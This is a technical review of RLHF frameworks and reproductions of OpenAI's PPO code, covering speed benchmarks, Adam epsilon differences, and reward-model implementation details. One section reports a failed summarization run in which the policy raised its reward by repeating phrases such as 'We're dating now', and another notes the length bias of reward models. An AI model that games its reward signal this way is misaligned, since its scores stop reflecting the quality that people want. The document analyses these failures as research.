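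The evidence from Yao and colleagues supports the claim that DeepSpeed-Chat runs the same three stages as InstructGPT, but not that it produces a similar improvement. To show the quality of its output, they give a sample conversation in which a trained model explains Microsoft to a six-year-old. They report no comparison with the SFT model or any other baseline, whether judged by humans or by a language model.

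### The engine that switches between generating and training

DeepSpeed-Chat's main technical contribution is its Hybrid Engine, which rearranges the policy across the GPUs between generation and training. In the benchmark, generation accounts for only about 20% of the computation but can take much of the time, because the policy runs once for each of 256 new tokens and the GPUs spend most of that time loading weights from memory instead of calculating. In training, the whole text already exists, so the model can process all its tokens in parallel, and calculation speed becomes the limit.

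During training, the engine uses ZeRO to divide the weights, gradients and optimizer data among the GPUs. This saves memory, but each GPU has to fetch the missing weights from the others, and during generation it would have to do so for every token. The engine therefore switches to tensor parallelism for generation if the model does not fit on one GPU. Each GPU keeps a fixed part of every layer and computes that part of the result, which reduces the traffic between GPUs. The engine also uses faster low-level code for generation.

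Yao and colleagues give these times and approximate prices for training Meta's OPT models on Microsoft's cloud:

| Policy | 8 A100 GPUs (80 GB each) | 64 A100 GPUs (80 GB each) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 4.1 hours, $132 | |
| OPT-13B | 9 hours, $290 | 1.25 hours, $320 |
| OPT-30B | 18 hours, $580 | 4 hours, $1,024 |
| OPT-66B | 2.1 days, $1,620 | 7.5 hours, $1,920 |
| OPT-175B | | 20 hours, $5,120 |

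Those figures cover only the third stage, PPO. All three stages took 13.6 hours for a 13-billion-parameter model on eight 40 GB A100s: 2.5 hours for supervised fine-tuning, 15 minutes for the reward model and 10.8 hours for PPO.

The runs are also smaller than OpenAI's. They make one pass over 131,900 prompts, with 256 tokens per prompt and 256 per response. OpenAI used 256,000 episodes and allowed responses of about 1,000 tokens. Yao and colleagues put the total at 135 million tokens, but 131,900 prompts and responses of that length contain only half as many, so either the number of prompts or the token total is wrong. Their total includes only prompts and responses, which suggests that the benchmark did not mix in pretraining text.

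The claim that DeepSpeed-Chat can train a 175-billion-parameter model in under a day needs the same caution. The $5,120 run used 64 A100s for 20 hours. Each A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training, so the run did at most about 17 petaflop/s-days of computation. That is less than a third of the 60 that OpenAI needed for its PPO-ptx model of the same size.

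### Is DeepSpeed-Chat really 15 times faster?

Yao and colleagues claim that DeepSpeed-Chat is over 15 times faster than existing systems. In their tests on several GPUs, it was 6 to 19 times faster than Colossal-AI, another open training system, and 1.4 to 10.5 times faster than a Hugging Face setup in which each GPU holds a full copy of the models. The speedup therefore depends heavily on which system is used for comparison, and they did not include trlX.

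Havrilla and colleagues made that comparison and found little difference at small sizes. The table shows their figures in samples per second per GPU. The last column gives speeds calculated from Yao and colleagues' times on eight GPUs, assuming 131,900 samples.

| Policy | DeepSpeed-Chat in the trlX comparison | trlX | DeepSpeed-Chat from its own eight-GPU times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 2.1 | 2.0 | |
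| OPT-6.7B | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| OPT-30B | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| OPT-66B | 0.076 | 0.043 | 0.09 |

For the two largest models, Havrilla and colleagues converted DeepSpeed-Chat's published times on 64 GPUs instead of running it themselves. According to them, those DeepSpeed-Chat runs used LoRA, while trlX trained all the parameters of the 30-billion-parameter model and half those of the 66-billion-parameter model. The two systems were therefore doing different amounts of work.

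The last column also shows that, for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, DeepSpeed-Chat's published time implies a speed about 2.5 times what Havrilla and colleagues measured for it. They write that they kept DeepSpeed-Chat's other benchmark settings, so the gap may come from different hardware or a slower configuration of DeepSpeed-Chat. Each team was measuring a competitor's software, which it had less reason to tune than its own. The comparison suggests that DeepSpeed-Chat's lead over trlX was far smaller than 15-fold, but it does not establish that the two were equally fast.

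### TRL, RL4LMs, ColossalChat and OpenRLHF

TRL, now maintained by Hugging Face, is older than both frameworks and initially inspired trlX. It began as a reimplementation of OpenAI's 2019 work on GPT-2, including its use of one model for both policy and value. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an early version of the PPO code in which the policy is a language model with an extra output for value predictions. Users could also have the policy share layers with the reference model.

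RL4LMs, released in 2022, offers online algorithms for medium-sized models and a wide range of tasks and metrics. The features Havrilla and colleagues list for it include none of trlX's methods for splitting large models across GPUs. ColossalChat, the RLHF part of Colossal-AI, has separate policy and value models. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the largest model Colossal-AI could train had 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU and 6.7 billion on a machine with 40 GB A100 GPUs.

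DeepSpeed-Chat and TRL place all four models on the same GPUs, which leaves little memory for generating large batches. OpenRLHF, open-sourced in August 2023, instead assigns the models to different GPUs and generates responses with vLLM, a library for fast text generation (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *OpenRLHF*). It keeps the policy and value models separate so that the value model can start from the reward model's weights, as in InstructGPT; this is not possible when the two are merged. It also includes a loss on pretraining text, which corresponds to the extra term in PPO-ptx.

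Hu and colleagues compared OpenRLHF with a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that they had tuned themselves. They had to fix bugs in DeepSpeed-Chat before its Hybrid Engine would work with Meta's Llama 2. OpenRLHF was 1.8 to 2.5 times faster. The table shows how many seconds each system took for 1,024 prompts, with 16 GPUs for the smaller model and 32 for the larger.

| Step | 7B, DeepSpeed-Chat | 7B, OpenRLHF | 70B, DeepSpeed-Chat | 70B, OpenRLHF |
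|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 590 | 263 | 3,473 | 2,253 |
| Updating the generator's weights | 66 | 4 | 1,158 | 112 |
| Computing probabilities and rewards | 74 | 33 | 2,013 | 323 |
| Training | 126 | 171 | 3,763 | 1,801 |
| Total | 855 | 471 | 10,407 | 4,489 |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, faster generation accounts for about 85% of the time saved, and the training step was slower in OpenRLHF. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it accounts for about a fifth. Hu and colleagues explain that giving each model its own GPUs avoids splitting the weights into too many pieces and moving them in and out of GPU memory. This overhead grows with model size.

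Training time in one benchmark is a poor guide to training time in another. Yao and colleagues' published time for a 66-billion-parameter policy trained with DeepSpeed-Chat is equivalent to about 23 minutes per 1,024 prompts on eight GPUs. Hu and colleagues needed 173 minutes on 32 GPUs to train a slightly larger policy on the same number of prompts with the same framework, which is about 30 times as much GPU time. Differences in reward and value model size, text length and hardware could all contribute. At the speeds Hu and colleagues measured, OpenAI's 256,000 episodes would take about 13 days with OpenRLHF and about 30 days with DeepSpeed-Chat, both on 32 GPUs.

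Unlike Yao and colleagues, Hu and colleagues also tested a trained model's quality. GPT-4 rated their 7-billion-parameter PPO model's answers better than the SFT model's in 63.5% of comparisons on 160 prompts, with a standard error of 3.8 points.

### Which frameworks are still maintained?

Of the early frameworks, TRL and OpenRLHF are clearly active in 2026, while development of trlX has stopped. The open-source software index ecosyste.ms lists the last change to trlX's code as more than two years old. One of trlX's requirements files still specifies 2022 versions of other libraries, so getting trlX to run with current models would take some work.

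The status of DeepSpeed-Chat, ColossalChat and RL4LMs is less clear. When Hugging Face released TRL 1.0 in March 2026, it compared nine libraries but did not include these three or trlX. This suggests that developers no longer see them as leading options, but it does not prove that all work on them has ended.

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) explains how training methods changed after PPO had made the combination of a policy, a reference model and a learned reward model look standard. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, a value model or sampling during training. Later methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) brought sampling back. GRPO needs no value model because it compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from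 an automatic check of the answer instead of a model of human preferences.

These changes have moved PPO out of the stable part of TRL, which includes trainers for supervised fine-tuning, reward models, DPO, GRPO and RLOO, another method without a value model. PPO is still available, but Hugging Face's *TRL* marks it as experimental. According to the TRL package page, experimental features may change or disappear in any release without notice. TRL therefore still includes the full three-stage recipe, but only the trainers for the first two stages are in its stable part.

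Hugging Face also replaced TRL's original PPO trainer with a rewritten one in release 0.12, according to the release notes *Major and breaking changes*. The new trainer has separate policy, reference, reward and value models. Hugging Face based it on Huang and colleagues' reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work and tested it on the same task with a 1-billion-parameter model. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a small GPT-4o model preferred the PPO model's summaries in 64.7% of cases, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model.

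TRL's default settings reflect that origin. Its number of passes over each batch and its KL coefficient match the summarization work, not InstructGPT. The default response limit is 53 tokens, far too few for most assistant answers. The trainer has no setting for mixing in pretraining text, so a user who wants PPO-ptx has to add it.

PPO is more central to OpenRLHF, which provides scripts for all three stages and still uses PPO with a value model as its default algorithm. It also offers six alternatives that don't use a value model. Its developers were still adding features in September 2026, according to OpenRLHF's project page. In 2024 the framework was distinctive for strictly separating its models, but all of them can now share the same GPUs. The main PPO example runs them that way and uses options that put idle components to sleep to free memory.

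Newer libraries also support PPO. veRL offers supervised fine-tuning as well as PPO, and its developers have tested it on models with 671 billion parameters. Hugging Face rates veRL's infrastructure demands as very high, whereas TRL can run on a single GPU. LLaMA-Factory, another popular library, uses TRL for its PPO training, so it depends on code that Hugging Face no longer promises to keep stable.

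## How closely can OpenAI's original code be matched?

Comparing learning curves can help show whether a new program does the same thing as OpenAI's, which speed and memory measurements cannot. In 2023 Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra made this comparison for OpenAI's 2019 code, *lm-human-preferences*, and described the work in Hugging Face's post on implementation details. They got the original running again, wrote a new version in PyTorch, the library most researchers now use, and revised it until the two programs had nearly the same learning curves on OpenAI's writing-style tasks. The most surprising obstacle was a standard optimizer that neither team had written.

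Huang had already used this approach on PPO itself. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) traces the revisions of OpenAI's official PPO code, some of which could produce results different from those in the original paper. Anyone trying to match a program therefore has to choose which version to match.

### Running the 2019 code again

Hugging Face could run OpenAI's code on only one kind of machine, a server with eight 32 GB Nvidia V100 GPUs. The code divides the whole batch among eight GPUs at once. It has no gradient accumulation, which would let it process the batch in smaller portions and add up the gradients before an update. A single GPU therefore runs out of memory, and so do eight V100s with 16 GB each. The newer A100 does not work with TensorFlow 1, the library OpenAI used. Only Amazon rented out such a server, for $31.21 an hour.

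Some of OpenAI's text data had also become corrupted or disappeared, so Hugging Face substituted similar public datasets. For the style tasks, it took prompts from a public copy of BookCorpus, a collection of books. That copy is already split into sentences, so Hugging Face skipped the step in which OpenAI's code looks for passages that start and end with a period. Hugging Face doesn't know whether the substitution affected performance.

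The missing data barely affects the comparison between the two programs, because both used the replacement text. But it means Hugging Face matched curves from a new run of OpenAI's code, not from OpenAI's 2019 experiments. The model was different too, since the public code handles only the smallest GPT-2, and its reward model was trained on judgments of a larger model's writing.

### Comparing the two programs

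Huang posted the new code on GitHub under the username vwxyzjn, in a repository called *lm-human-preference-details*. Its README compares complete training runs on the sentiment and descriptiveness tasks, with 10 random seeds for each. Several seeds are necessary because the policy samples its responses at random, so even two runs of the same program differ. The comparison covers 17 quantities, including the reward-model score, the KL divergence and the value model's error.

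Hugging Face describes the curves as nearly identical based on charts, and gives no numerical measure of the remaining gap. Comparing so many quantities makes the test stricter, because a program with an error in its value model might still reach the right score, but its value error curve would probably differ.

To match the original this closely, the new code had to copy many small conventions, such as padding, initial weights, sampling temperature and whitening. It also had to copy behavior that a programmer would normally avoid. For example, Hugging Face's library can stop generating at the end token, but the team turned this off to match OpenAI's fixed-length responses. They also believe they found a bug in the original code, whose eight processes use different random seeds for sampling but the same seed for shuffling the data.

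Learning curves can show a mismatch but not its cause, because a small difference in an early update changes every later response. Hugging Face therefore recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program, along with its training metrics for the first two epochs. Given this data, the new code should produce the same metrics. If it doesn't, the discrepancy must come from how it calculates the update, not from sampling or the reward model.

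A reimplementation can closely match OpenAI's released code without matching everything in OpenAI's paper. The code raises or lowers the KL coefficient β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives a target of 10 for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, while Hugging Face lists 6 for both tasks. Hugging Face also did not repeat the human evaluation, in which labelers preferred OpenAI's fine-tuned 774-million-parameter models to the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

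### Why the same Adam settings give different updates

Both programs use Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. It keeps a running average of the parameter's gradient $g_t$ and another of the squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are unrelated to the KL coefficient β. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects them by dividing by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, where $t$ is the number of updates so far. It then adds a small constant ε to the square root of the average squared gradient, to prevent division by zero, and divides the average gradient by the result.

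PyTorch makes the corrections first and adds ε afterwards. With $\alpha$ for the learning rate and $\theta$ for the parameter, its update is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)} + \varepsilon}$$

TensorFlow moves both corrections into the learning rate and adds its constant, $\hat\varepsilon$, to the uncorrected square root:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \hat\varepsilon}$$

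Both formulas appear in the 2014 paper by Kingma and Ba that introduced Adam. To compare them, multiply the top and bottom of PyTorch's fraction by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. The result has the same form as TensorFlow's update, except that the constant in the denominator is now $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), a theoretical study of the optimizer, derives the same conversion. The two updates are equivalent if

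$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$$

But users of both libraries enter a fixed number, and a programmer who moves code from one to the other will naturally keep the same one. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and the default $\beta_2 = 0.999$, PyTorch's effective constant at the first update is $10^{-5} \times \sqrt{0.001}$, or about $3.2 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's. It grows to $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ after 10 updates, $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ after 100 and $8.0 \times 10^{-6}$ after 1,000. OpenAI's style runs used 2 million episodes in batches of 1,024, with four updates per batch, or about 7,800 updates in total. The constants therefore differ noticeably for roughly the first eighth of training.

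A smaller constant makes the step larger, but the difference is small where the corrected square root is much larger than ε, as *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026) explains. The first update is the simplest example, because its corrected averages are just the gradient and its square. The table gives the size of that update as a fraction of the learning rate, calculated from the two formulas with both constants set to $10^{-5}$.

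| Size of the gradient | PyTorch | TensorFlow | PyTorch ÷ TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.969 | 1.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.760 | 1.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.909 | 0.240 | 3.8 |
| 0.00001 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 16 |
| 0.000001 | 0.091 | 0.003 | 29 |

The choice of library makes almost no difference for parameters with large gradients, but PyTorch's first step can be up to 32 times as large for parameters with tiny gradients. The effect on the whole model therefore depends on how many of its gradients are small, which cannot be determined from the formulas alone.

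### How much the optimizer changed training

Hugging Face measured the effect on the recorded data by running the new code with PyTorch's Adam, then with a custom version that follows TensorFlow's formula.

| After two epochs | OpenAI's code, TensorFlow Adam | New code, PyTorch Adam | New code, TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratios clipped by PPO | 0.0046 | 0.0202 | 0.0052 |
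| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Approximate KL from the initial policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Variance of the log-probability changes | 0.00072 | 0.00467 | 0.00073 |

With PyTorch's Adam, PPO clipped 4.4 times as many ratios as in OpenAI's program, and the approximate KL divergence was about six times as high. One token became 1.81 times as likely, while no token in OpenAI's program became more than 1.23 times as likely. The custom optimizer brought all of these values close to the originals. Since the last two columns differ only in the optimizer, this is strong evidence that the placement of ε caused the gap.

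These measurements come from the start of training, when the two constants are furthest apart. With one minibatch per batch, each pass over a batch is a single update, so two epochs may mean as few as two updates. Hugging Face argues that the effect could build up because the average change in log-probability was 1.7 times as large with PyTorch's Adam. That would raise the next KL penalty by the same factor, and the policy might then focus on reducing the penalty instead of improving its score. Hugging Face suggests that this may be related to the negative KL estimates that sometimes appear in RLHF training, but it did not test the idea.

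In complete training runs, the choice of optimizer made little difference for the small GPT-2. With GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), PyTorch's Adam caused much larger spikes in the score and the KL divergence, especially on the sentiment task. In one run the KL divergence reached 17.5, nearly three times the target of 6. Hugging Face interprets this as over-optimization but reports no evaluation of the resulting text by people or another model.

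Hugging Face concludes from these runs that the problem affects larger models more. Two model sizes are thin evidence for a trend, but there is a plausible mechanism. If typical gradients shrink as models grow, a fixed ε shrinks a large model's updates more, and switching to PyTorch's formula enlarges them more. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) varied ε while training language models on Wikipedia text. Values from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-6}$ changed the loss by less than 0.07, but raising ε to $10^{-4}$ increased it by 0.10 in a network of width 256 and by 0.30 in one of width 1,024. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of how to scale up transformers, adjusts ε for both the width and the depth of the network.

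### Has later work confirmed the effect?

The natural follow-up would be to compare both versions of Adam on a model with several billion parameters. Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction of the summarization work, which has the same first author, used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters but did not include this comparison. It used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ in every stage, and none of its 25 numbered implementation details concerns the difference between PyTorch and TensorFlow. Hugging Face also chose its own learning rate, so it was no longer trying to reproduce OpenAI's updates one by one.

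Other researchers have studied the size of ε instead of its placement. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning tends to use larger values than supervised learning. The closest evidence for language models comes from *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), where DPO training often became unstable and raising ε made sudden collapses less common. The suggested explanation is that a very small ε makes Adam take steps of roughly constant size even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. This fits Hugging Face's account of overly aggressive updates. However, DPO has no value model or PPO clipping, and the paper reports an observation from tuning, not a controlled test.

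A larger ε also slows learning. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* suggests compensating with a higher learning rate, but that may not restore the original behavior. In simulated control tasks, *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) raised ε from $10^{-8}$ to as much as 1, which generally made the policy more random and tended to reduce its return. A higher learning rate recovered only part of the lost return. Those values of ε are far above those in the RLHF code, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be at $10^{-5}$.

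In pretraining, by contrast, larger early updates can help. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that lowering ε from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$, PyTorch's default, allowed larger updates early in training, yet the gradients settled sooner and the loss fell faster. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) found similar final results for every value it tested between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-15}$. It also found that Adam's corrections for starting its averages at zero helped early in training but hardly changed the final model. Larger early steps are therefore not harmful in general, but they may be riskier in PPO, where the policy generates its own training data and an early mistake affects what it learns from next.

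None of these experiments compares the two formulas in PPO on a language model, so the evidence for the claim about larger models still comes from GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL. The difference is likely to matter less for InstructGPT. OpenAI's appendix gives $\beta_2 = 0.95$ instead of 0.999, which means PyTorch's effective constant starts only 4.5 times smaller than TensorFlow's. After 50 of InstructGPT's roughly 4,000 updates, the two constants are within 4%. If a reimplementation copies OpenAI's learning rate but leaves $\beta_2$ at PyTorch's default, the mismatch lasts longer.

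### The summarization run that failed

Hugging Face left the 2019 summarization tasks out of its reproduction because it found training slow and brittle. Its one documented attempt, on Reddit posts, took almost four days, or about $3,000 at Amazon's price, and used only about 30% of the GPUs' capacity. These problems probably don't point to an error in Hugging Face's reimplementation, because the log linked for the attempt is in the project that holds the runs of OpenAI's own code, and vwxyzjn lists Reddit summarization curves only for that code.

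*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls OpenAI's 2019 summarizers "smart copiers". The version trained on 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, but it skipped irrelevant openings such as greetings. Copying kept the summaries accurate. OpenAI's researchers judged 26 of its 30 Reddit summaries to be free of unsupported statements, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning.

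In Hugging Face's run the reward went up, but the policy did not become a smart copier. The conference version of Hugging Face's post prints three of its responses:

| Reddit post | Response | Score | KL | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about a trading card | A relevant sentence, then an unrelated news story about a jailed family | −0.48 | 11.37 | −0.82 |
| Whether to cut off unsupportive relatives | "We're dating now", over and over | 2.09 | 19.45 | 1.50 |
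| A defeat in a video game | "Kill them", over and over | 0.79 | 10.82 | 0.46 |

The response that began sensibly received the lowest score, and a useless repetition received the highest. OpenAI's method rescales the reward model so that the starting model's responses have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which would put a score of 2.09 about two standard deviations above average. The KL penalty did little to discourage the repetition, deducting only 0.59 from the score of 2.09. The totals imply a penalty coefficient of about 0.03, the value OpenAI used for this task.

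One likely cause is that OpenAI used online data collection for its main summarization models, in which people kept judging new samples as the policy changed. OpenAI trained the reward model at the start and retrained it 19 times along the way. If the policy found a repetition that scored highly, labelers could reject examples of it, and the retrained reward model could then score it lower. The public code supports only offline collection, where the reward model stays fixed. OpenAI's own offline model often wrote inaccurate summaries, and labelers preferred the online model's Reddit summaries in 64% of comparisons.

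The smaller GPT-2 and the replaced data could also have contributed, and one run is not enough to tell these causes apart. OpenAI warned that its summarization results varied considerably between training runs.

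## Which choices mattered in preparing data and training the reward model?

In 2024 Hugging Face rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarization pipeline. It listed 25 implementation details, and the first 19 come before PPO: they concern the data, the general setup, supervised fine-tuning and the reward model. Hugging Face measured an alternative for only two of those 19. It took most of the others from OpenAI's code or paper and gave a reason for them, but did not train a model without them. OpenAI tested several of its own choices but often published only the conclusion. The evidence is therefore uneven:

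| Choice | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Separate end and padding tokens | Inferred | The way the loss skips padding |
| Cutting long posts at a paragraph | Inferred | No comparison |
| Space at the start of each response | Inferred | No comparison |
| 16 epochs of supervised fine-tuning | Measured | OpenAI's reward scores and human ratings, without figures |
| Supervised loss on responses only | Tried informally | Lower benchmark scores otherwise, without figures |
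| Starting the reward model from the SFT model | Measured | Up to 2% more accuracy on the HH dataset, little difference at OpenAI |
| Scale of the output layer's starting weights | Inferred | No comparison |
| Reading the score at the end token | Inferred | Scores within individual responses |
| Setting the zero point | Inferred | The loss leaves it open |
| One epoch for the reward model | Measured | OpenAI's validation loss, without figures |
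| Training on a whole ranking at once | Measured | OpenAI's validation accuracy, without figures |
| Explicit reward model instead of DPO's implicit one | Measured | Three model sizes with four seeds each |

### Teaching the model to stop

GPT-2 has no official padding token. Pretraining doesn't need one, because developers join texts end to end, with an end token between them, and cut the result into pieces of equal length. Supervised fine-tuning uses separate examples of different lengths, which must be padded, and many programmers reuse the end token for this. The training code leaves padding tokens out of the loss, so it leaves out the real end token as well. The table shows this for a four-token summary.

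| | We | broke | up | . | End | Padding | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different tokens | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| One shared token | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

If padding and end-of-sequence share a token, fine-tuning never teaches the model to stop after the period. Hugging Face warns that such a model will often keep writing, but its own final models always learned to end their summaries. It did not train a matching model with a shared token, so the size of the effect is unknown. A pretrained model has seen end tokens before and may still stop some of the time. But the mechanism is simple, and a separate token adds almost no overhead.

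OpenAI's 2019 code already kept the two tokens apart. According to Hugging Face, it gives padding a number beyond the end of GPT-2's vocabulary. The network cannot look up that number, so Hugging Face's version replaces it with an ordinary token and marks the position to be ignored. The program also has to number the real tokens as if the padding were not there, because the model uses position numbers.

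For supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training, Hugging Face puts padding on the right, after the response. For generation, padding has to go on the left so that the first new token directly follows the prompt. The reward model is therefore trained on right-padded text but scores left-padded text. This mismatch turned out to be harmless, changing the average score from the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model by only about 0.0005.

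### Long posts, spaces and length limits

In the summarization task, each prompt contains the name of the Reddit forum, the title, the post and finally the cue "TL;DR:". OpenAI limited prompts to 512 tokens. If a prompt exceeds this limit, the code deletes the post's last paragraph by cutting at the final line break. In Hugging Face's example, this shortens a prompt from 519 tokens to 449.

A simple cut after 512 tokens would have removed only seven tokens, including the cue for the model to start summarizing. Cutting seven tokens from the post instead would have kept the cue but left an unfinished sentence before it. Deleting the paragraph avoids both problems but removes more of the post. The reference summary's writer had read the whole post, so the summary may mention something from the missing paragraph. Training on such a pair would encourage the model to invent facts. Hugging Face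 did not measure either effect.

The space at the start of a response matters because GPT-style tokenizers usually store a word together with the space before it. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " he" is token 339, while "he" without the space is a different token. OpenAI's prompt ends right after the colon, and each response begins with a space. If the prompt ended with the space instead, the model would have to continue with a word that has no space before it, a sequence that is rare in its pretraining data. Hugging Face warns of odd output in this case but gives no example.

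Length limits also depend on the tokenizer. OpenAI filtered the reference summaries to at most 48 GPT-2 tokens. Hugging Face used Pythia, a family of open models whose tokenizer encodes the same summaries in up to 53 tokens. Keeping the limit of 48 would cut off the longest summaries, along with their end tokens.

The comparison data has no such filter. Its summaries are up to 169 tokens long, so applying the 53-token limit would cut off the end token of many responses, which is where the reward model gives its score. Hugging Face instead padded these examples to a larger common length.

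The preferred summaries in the comparison data are also slightly longer, with a median of 32 tokens compared with 30 for the rejected ones. A reward model can learn this preference for length and exaggerate it. In 2020 OpenAI asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

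### When more fine-tuning beats a lower loss

InstructGPT used 16 epochs of supervised fine-tuning, while Hugging Face's reproduction, which follows OpenAI's 2020 setup, used one. Part of the difference comes from the size of the datasets. Sixteen epochs on InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations cover about 204,000 examples, while one epoch on the Reddit summaries Hugging Face used covers about 117,000. But OpenAI used smaller batches for InstructGPT, so the two smaller InstructGPT models received about seven times as many updates as Hugging Face's models.

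Ouyang and colleagues accepted a worsening validation loss because the answers kept improving. Loss and quality can diverge because the loss measures how well the model predicts one particular wording. Suppose an answer could begin in five equally good ways. A model that gives each opening a probability of 20% has an average loss of 1.61 on the opening. A model that has overfit, giving 90% to one opening and 2.5% to each of the others, has an average loss of 2.97, but its answers are just as good.

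This explanation fits OpenAI's result but does not prove that 16 epochs is the right number elsewhere. Neither Hugging Face nor Havrilla and colleagues report varying the number of epochs. For their summarization models, Havrilla and colleagues chose the SFT model with the best ROUGE score, which measures the overlap in wording with the reference summary. ROUGE has the same weakness as the loss, since a good summary in different words scores poorly.

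Another choice is which tokens count in the supervised loss. On the HH dataset, Havrilla and colleagues trained only on the assistant's reply, not on the conversation before it. Supervised fine-tuning still lowered their models' scores on public benchmarks, and they report, without giving figures, that the drop was larger when they trained on entire dialogues.

### The reward model's starting weights

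A reward model can start from the pretrained model or from the SFT model, which has already seen text in the right format. Havrilla and colleagues found that starting from the SFT model raised accuracy on held-out HH comparisons by up to 2%. Each additional 10,000 training comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8% in their experiments, so starting from the SFT model helped at most as much as adding about 11,000 comparisons.

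That gain may not carry over to InstructGPT. Havrilla and colleagues had trained their SFT models on the preferred replies from the HH comparisons, so the reward model started from weights already trained on half of its data. OpenAI trained its SFT models on separate demonstrations and found similar results whether the reward model started from GPT-3 or from the SFT model. In the conference version of the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that they fine-tuned GPT-3 and do not mention starting from an SFT model. Starting from the SFT model is a sensible default, but a reproduction that starts from a different model will probably perform almost as well.

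The program draws the new output layer's weights at random, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the network's width. The formula in OpenAI's 2020 paper is easy to misread as a much smaller standard deviation. This affects the model's first scores, which the layer computes by multiplying its $d$ inputs by the weights and adding up the results. If each input is about 1 in size, the code's value gives first scores with a standard deviation of about 1. Mistaking the paper's figure for the standard deviation of the weights reduces that to about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.02 in a network of width 2,048.

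Training may not erase this difference. Hugging Face's reward models were trained for about 1,450 updates, with a learning rate that started at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and fell along a cosine curve. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so an output weight could move by about 0.002 in total. That is a tenth of its typical starting size under the code's version, but over four times that size under the misreading. The layers below can compensate by producing larger activations, so only an experiment could show whether the difference would hurt accuracy or the spread of the scores.

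None of these projects report that experiment, but later code has kept OpenAI's value. A script by vwxyzjn for loading the 2024 reward models uses it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, also lists it in *Reward Modeling (RM)*, the documentation for the program that trained the reward model for Tulu 3, Ai2's openly released family of assistants. This shows that the value works, but other values might work too.

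There is better evidence that the random seed can matter. In 2020 OpenAI trained between 3 and 10 reward models with different seeds and kept the best, because both the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data affected the results. Hugging Face's results varied less across its four seeds per model size, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points in overall validation accuracy. Hugging Face also used one learning rate for every stage and model size, whereas OpenAI had tried at least seven for each reward model.

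### Which token carries the score?

A reward model computes a number at every token, but the pairwise loss uses only one of them. The others receive no direct training. Hugging Face prints the numbers for a summary that ends "leave me alone?":

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

In one example summary, the reward model's output at the end token, which is used as the score, is 0.65. A program that read the output one token too early would get 0.24, and one that read it two tokens too early would get −1.83. Earlier in the summary, the output falls as low as −7.04. Hugging Face found that outputs before the end token were almost always negative in every reward model it examined. Reading the wrong token would produce wrong scores without causing an error message.

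Hugging Face's two studies disagree about which token OpenAI's 2020 code reads the score from. The 2023 blog post describes it as the token before the end token. The 2024 reproduction reads the score at the end token itself, by finding the first padding token and stepping back one place.

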